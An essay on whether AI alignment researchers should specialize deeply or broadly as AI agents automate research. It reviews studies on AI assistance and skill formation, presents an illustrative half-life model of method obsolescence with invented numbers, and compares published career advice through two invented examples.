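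If this view is right, checking should become the bottleneck, and people who learn a method with AI help should be worse at finding its faults. The first prediction has some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

Suppose that running experiments takes 80 per cent of a project's time and judgement takes 20 per cent. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 per cent as long as before (0.2 + 0.8/10), and judgement fills 71 per cent of that time. These numbers are invented, but any large gain in execution speed would raise judgement's share of the time.

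A shortage of judgement is a reason to specialize deeply only if doing so improves judgement. Some errors are easier to catch with a second method, as the comparison of SAE probes with ordinary linear probes showed.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. A randomly chosen group at each company received an AI coding assistant. Access to it increased the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

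That fits the case for breadth, but the assistant was an early one that mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Also, the case for depth is about subtle errors, and the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of those.

Experts fared worse in a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

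The slowdown is a poor guide to how current tools affect developers' speed. In February 2026, METR reported that developers who returned for a later round of the study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the study probably missed some of the largest gains.

The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant to the choice between depth and breadth. If experts working on familiar code misjudged how much AI was helping them, a newcomer to a method may do the same. METR (2026) cited its earlier research on such misjudgments when it criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about risk.

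Programming experience also differs from experience with a research method. Someone who has written Python for ten years may never have trained a reward model. Researchers could test the value of depth more directly by giving AI help to RLHF specialists and interpretability specialists, asking both groups to do an RLHF project, and having other experts look for errors in the results.

### Learning a tool with AI help

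Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a situation closer to that of someone learning a new method. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python but not Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant.

The group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz taken without AI, while the other group averaged 67 per cent. The AI group had finished the earlier task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which asked why a piece of code failed. This is consistent with the case for depth, since debugging is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work.

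Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged below 40 per cent, while those who asked for explanations or asked about the underlying concepts averaged 65 per cent or more. But the participants chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI assistant's design affects learning. They assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but on a later exam without it, its users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised with neither. The hint version raised practice scores by 127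 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

Other research has similar findings. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes controlled experiments in which AI repeatedly improved people's immediate performance, but their later ability without it stayed flat or fell. The results depended on how people interacted with the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was unavailable.

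These tasks lasted hours or weeks, and most of the learners were beginners. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The study is observational, but its patterns fit the idea that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better. Contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person seem to admit mainly the second group. Two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work, so a mentor can infer less about someone's skill from a finished project than before.

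The experiments therefore support both arguments. AI can help people get a working result sooner with an unfamiliar method, but it can also leave them less able to tell when the result is wrong.

How much harm that weakness does depends on how many results there are and how people use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent produces 20 results a week, two of which contain a subtle flaw. A specialist who catches 80 per cent of flaws accepts 0.4 flawed results a week on average, and a newcomer who catches 30 per cent accepts 1.4. If the agent produced only two results a week, with the same rate of flaws, the newcomer would accept a flawed one about every seven weeks. The newcomer's mistakes would do little harm in early exploration, where later experiments can correct them, but could be serious in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

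### Which skills are most exposed?

The table applies this evidence to the four layers of skill. Matching the evidence to the layers is a judgement, since none of the studies measured them separately.

| Layer | Signs that AI can do the work | Signs that people still need the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Agents did almost all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues | Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic |
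| Method | Agents chose and refined training methods for Chen and colleagues | Checking a method calls for debugging skill, which people learned less well with AI help |
| General research skill | Agents reviewed literature and ran robustness checks | Agents dropped good ideas too early and misjudged criticism |
| Problem | Little direct evidence | People chose the failures and the benchmarks |

Skill with tools seems most likely to lose value as AI systems do more of the research, and understanding of the problem least likely. In the two middle layers, some skills are more at risk than others. Running a standard method is more likely to lose value than knowing how it fails. Similarly, agents can carry out a planned experiment more reliably than they can recognize that the plan was bad.

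In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments, which he considers the most obvious fit for current AI, from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it.

The problem layer's low exposure to automation may partly reflect how hard that layer is to test. Agents improve fastest where someone can score their work, and evaluators need scores to track that progress, so a shortage of good measures slows automation and also makes it harder to detect. Even the more detailed attempts to measure automation rely on opinion. Epoch AI, for example, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and used its own judgement to rate how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

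Any ranking could also change quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in 15 months, AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the results in a benchmark of published research to reproducing nearly all of them. Humans may also lose their advantage in choosing what to do next. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time five months later.

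## How deep should a researcher go, and in what?

AI agents may reduce the time it takes to learn a second method, but a researcher still has to decide how much time to give the first. The value of specializing in a method depends mainly on how long the field uses it and how useful its specialists are afterwards. A simple model shows how these two factors interact. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the tradeoff but does not estimate the output of any real career.

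### An illustrative model

Three researchers produce different amounts of useful work each year.

| Researcher | While the method is in use | After the field drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| T-shaped researcher | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Generalist | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the method has a half-life of h years, meaning an even chance that the field drops it within that time, and that the risk is the same every year. Over a horizon of H years, the expected share of time in which the method is in use is

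q = (1 − 2^(−H/h)) / (ln 2 × H/h)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. This is the chance that the method is still in use, averaged over the whole period. With a horizon of five years and a half-life of two, q is 0.475, so the specialist averages 0.475 × 1.5 + 0.525 × 0.5, or 0.98 a year.

| Yearly average over five years | Specialist | Generalist | T-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of two years (q = 0.475) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
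| Half-life of four years (q = 0.669) | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Half-life of two years, but the specialist still produces 0.8 after the drop | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Doubling the method's half-life adds 0.19 to the specialist's average, and raising their post-drop output from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.16. Carry-over, the share of a skill's value that remains when a researcher changes methods, therefore matters about as much as the method's half-life. Researchers also have more control over carry-over. An SAE specialist can't decide how long the field will use SAEs, but can spend less time on lowering reconstruction error and more on testing rival explanations of what a model does.

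The assumption in the last row is generous to the specialist, who keeps full output before the drop and has the T-shaped researcher's output after it. At a half-life of two years, the specialist needs an output of only about 0.62 after the drop to match the T-shaped researcher overall.

With the original numbers, the T-shaped researcher does best when the half-life is between about 1.6 and 3.1 years. Below that range the generalist does best, and above it the specialist does. If four-fifths of methods survived each year, the same rate used earlier to illustrate turnover among agendas, the half-life would be 3.1 years, on the boundary between the T-shaped researcher and the specialist. Nobody knows the real rate well enough to say which side of that boundary alignment research is on.

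The comparison also depends on the time horizon. At a half-life of two years, the specialist leads the T-shaped researcher by 1.22 to 1.16 over two years. Over ten years the specialist averages only 0.78, but that assumes they never learn another method.

### What the model leaves out

Real specialists learn new methods. Suppose the specialist produces 0.5 for a year after each drop and then returns to 1.5 with a new method. A method with a half-life of two years lasts 2.9 years on average (2/ln 2), so the specialist's long-run average is (2.9 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5)/3.9, or 1.24. A T-shaped researcher with the same delay averages 1.17. The specialist stays ahead if relearning takes less than about two years, although a T-shaped researcher would probably relearn faster.

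*AGI safety career advice* describes deep learning as much shallower than physics or mathematics, and says that people who can program can start research with first-year undergraduate mathematics. This gives some reason to expect only a short delay after a move into a new area. But starting research is easier than regaining a specialist's level, and the first papers after a move tend to have less impact.

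Crowding could reduce the specialist's 1.5. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew roughly 20-fold in three years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Neel Nanda attributes much of his own success to entering interpretability when it was tiny. He says people who join a fast-growing field early can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Someone who learns the same techniques after hundreds of others gets less from the same depth.

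Comparing averages also leaves out the chance of a breakthrough. With a half-life of two years, a method has an 18 per cent chance of lasting all five years, and in that case the specialist averages 1.5, more than either of the others can reach. If progress depends on a few exceptional results, that chance could justify a lower average. But depth can discourage risky work, because a researcher with working code and a reliable recipe for papers gives up more by trying something that may fail.

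The field can spread this risk in a way that one person can't. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls a portfolio of research bets the only position one can confidently defend, given the uncertainty about even the near future. A hundred specialists spread across twenty methods would give the field such a portfolio, but if all of them specialized in SAEs, that one method's failure would set them all back. The field could therefore need more specialists in neglected methods even if each of them would be safer as a generalist.

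Finally, the model uses the same numbers for everyone. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that personal fit probably determines most of a person's impact in these jobs. At a half-life of two years, the best and worst profiles in the model differ by only about 6 per cent, so even a modest difference in fit would matter more than the choice of profile.

### Three questions about a real choice

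No one can look up their own carry-over or their method's half-life, but a researcher can ask questions that bear on both:

1. Which layer does the depth lie in: the problem, the method, the tools or general research skill?
2. What result would show that the method is failing?
3. Which other method would the skill serve next?

How much of a researcher's skill carries over depends most on the layer they specialize in. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter. He expects that people will still be needed for at least another 18 months to judge whether a precise question captures the right concern. This forecast covers a short period compared with a career, but it fits the experiments on research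 agents.

Researchers should answer the second question before they have spent a year on the method, so that a bad answer wastes less work. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* recommends starting with the uncertain parts of a project that reveal the most per unit of time. Suppose a project needs eight weeks to train a better SAE and one week to compare an existing SAE with a linear probe. If the comparison has a 30 per cent chance of ending the project and the training has a 40 per cent chance, the two steps take 6.6 weeks on average with the comparison first (1 + 0.7 × 8) and 8.6 weeks with the training first (8 + 0.6 × 1).

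A method can go out of fashion without failing, as work on models' written reasoning did before its revival. Losing to a simple baseline on a practical task is strong evidence that a method is failing, much stronger than a drop in the number of papers about it.

The third question needs an answer specific enough for a colleague to confirm or dispute, such as "I could train crosscoders to compare two models" rather than "My skills are transferable." If the only answer is a newer version of the same method, one disappointing test could make both versions obsolete. It also helps to ask whether the likely next change would add to the skill or replace it.

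### A new graduate

Leila, an invented example, has a physics degree, programs well and has a one-year grant. She is considering working on SAEs because there are many tutorials on them.

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda describes a similar case, in which a recent graduate asked him whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing an agenda before learning the basics. Nanda replied that a newcomer would probably learn more about whether the work suited them from a small weekend project than from reading. He added that trying things helps less with judging whether an agenda could make AI safer. Leila could learn from a weekend project that she enjoys using SAEs, but not whether people will still want them in two years.

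Nanda recommends spending at most a month, about 200 working hours, on the basics. The techniques he considers essential are linear probes, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), finding the texts that most strongly activate a unit, and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Newcomers need to be able to use an SAE, but not to train one. A month is a short time to gain a working knowledge of four techniques, so Leila has time for this much breadth whatever she does afterwards.

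She could then go deep in a problem, such as telling deception from honest mistakes, and start with SAEs. She might decide in advance to change methods if, after a month, she has found nothing with SAEs that she would have missed by using a probe or reading the model's written reasoning. She could then switch to probes or behavioural tests of deliberately flawed models.

If she specialized in designing better SAEs instead, her answers would be weaker. Nanda considers small improvements to SAE design a fad that is nearly over, including in papers he worked on. He still recommends SAEs as a tool.

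Over a one-year horizon with a half-life of two years, the specialist scores 1.35 in the model and the T-shaped researcher scores 1.22. This isn't a good reason for Leila to specialize completely, because the model's specialist has already learned the method. She also has to find another grant or a job when the year ends.

### A mid-career engineer

Marek, another invented example, has spent 15 years building payment systems and has never trained a model. He has deep knowledge of tools and a general engineering skill, the ability to work in large codebases that nobody fully understands. He wonders whether to spend a year learning RLHF first.

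80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers could apply immediately for jobs carrying out experimental safety research, even without a background in machine learning. It also reports a rough test from Google DeepMind, which was interested in interviewing candidates who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. The test is less informative about a candidate now that AI agents can do much of the reproduction.

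Marek's experience may stay useful even with agents doing the engineering. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he expected senior engineering skills to be much harder to automate than the ability to write small programs, and to stay useful substantially longer. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Both accounts date from 2025, and coding agents have improved since, so Marek's advantage may not last.

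He could look for a job that uses his depth now. Nanda describes a small engineering team at Google DeepMind that speeds up the work of its safety researchers, and says a good engineer could be useful there while knowing almost nothing about research. He could also look for a job putting safety techniques into products, but MATS Research found that the largest developers fill most of those jobs with engineers they already employ.

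Marek's skill would be useful for many methods, because reinforcement learning on human preferences and on checkable answers both need reliable systems. If he produced 1.2 after a drop instead of 0.5, his average at a half-life of two years would be 1.34. But he lacks knowledge of the problem, and without it he could build an efficient system for an experiment that tests the wrong thing. He should probably spend his first months of study on what can go wrong with AI systems and what would count as evidence. His warning sign is agents making large changes to a shared codebase that he no longer needs to correct.

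### How published advice compares

In his guide, Nanda recommends breadth for longer than a month. He advises newcomers to follow a few weeks of short starter projects with sprints of one or two weeks, changing project after each sprint unless the current one looks truly promising. He calls this "breadth over depth", but the breadth is mostly across projects within interpretability, so the advice is compatible with specializing in a subfield. Someone who followed it would also end up focusing, because they would stay with a project that kept going well.

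*How to do a PhD in AI safety* is closer to the T shape. It suggests having one main project and one side project at a time, and warns that a student's favourite method is very unlikely to suit every important problem. It also tells students to avoid crowded areas and to develop an agenda different from their supervisor's. Doing so would reduce crowding but could make useful supervision harder to get.

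*How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, an older essay by a doctoral student in AI governance, makes the clearest case for narrow focus. It tells newcomers to "go narrow", because an expert treatment of a small problem is worth more than being the 10,000th most qualified person on many topics. The student had followed a senior colleague's advice to concentrate on publication norms in AI research. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 started an argument about those norms, and the student's record of researchers' reactions grew into a case study.

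The focus in this example was a problem, studied with methods that included cataloguing tweets, running regressions and interviewing about 40 AI researchers. The same essay warns against becoming known for only one topic. The example therefore supports going deep on a problem, but gives little support for learning only one technique.

Readers disagreed about whether the essay applies to alignment. One objected that senior people in AI governance can divide the work into smaller problems and hand them out, which is harder in a field without an agreed paradigm. Another thought the advice applied at least to technical safety research, since nearly all new doctoral students in AI have bad ideas at first. Neither had data on how beginners who started with narrow or broad work fared later.

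For people already in the field, MATS Research recommends broad exposure to forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different agendas. This breadth helps a researcher notice when an agenda's assumptions no longer hold, and it doesn't require learning to use every method. *AI rewards generalists who can build new skills*, which is about technology careers in general, predicts that AI will broaden many people's roles, except in jobs where seniority comes from ever deeper expertise. Several research jobs fit that description.

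All of this advice is opinion from people whose own approach worked, and Nanda tells listeners to treat his general advice with great caution. He also warns that people tend to think they need more of what they already overdo. A researcher who has started five projects and finished none may find "breadth over depth" appealing but would probably gain more from "go narrow". Someone in their third year of tuning one technique may need to broaden instead.
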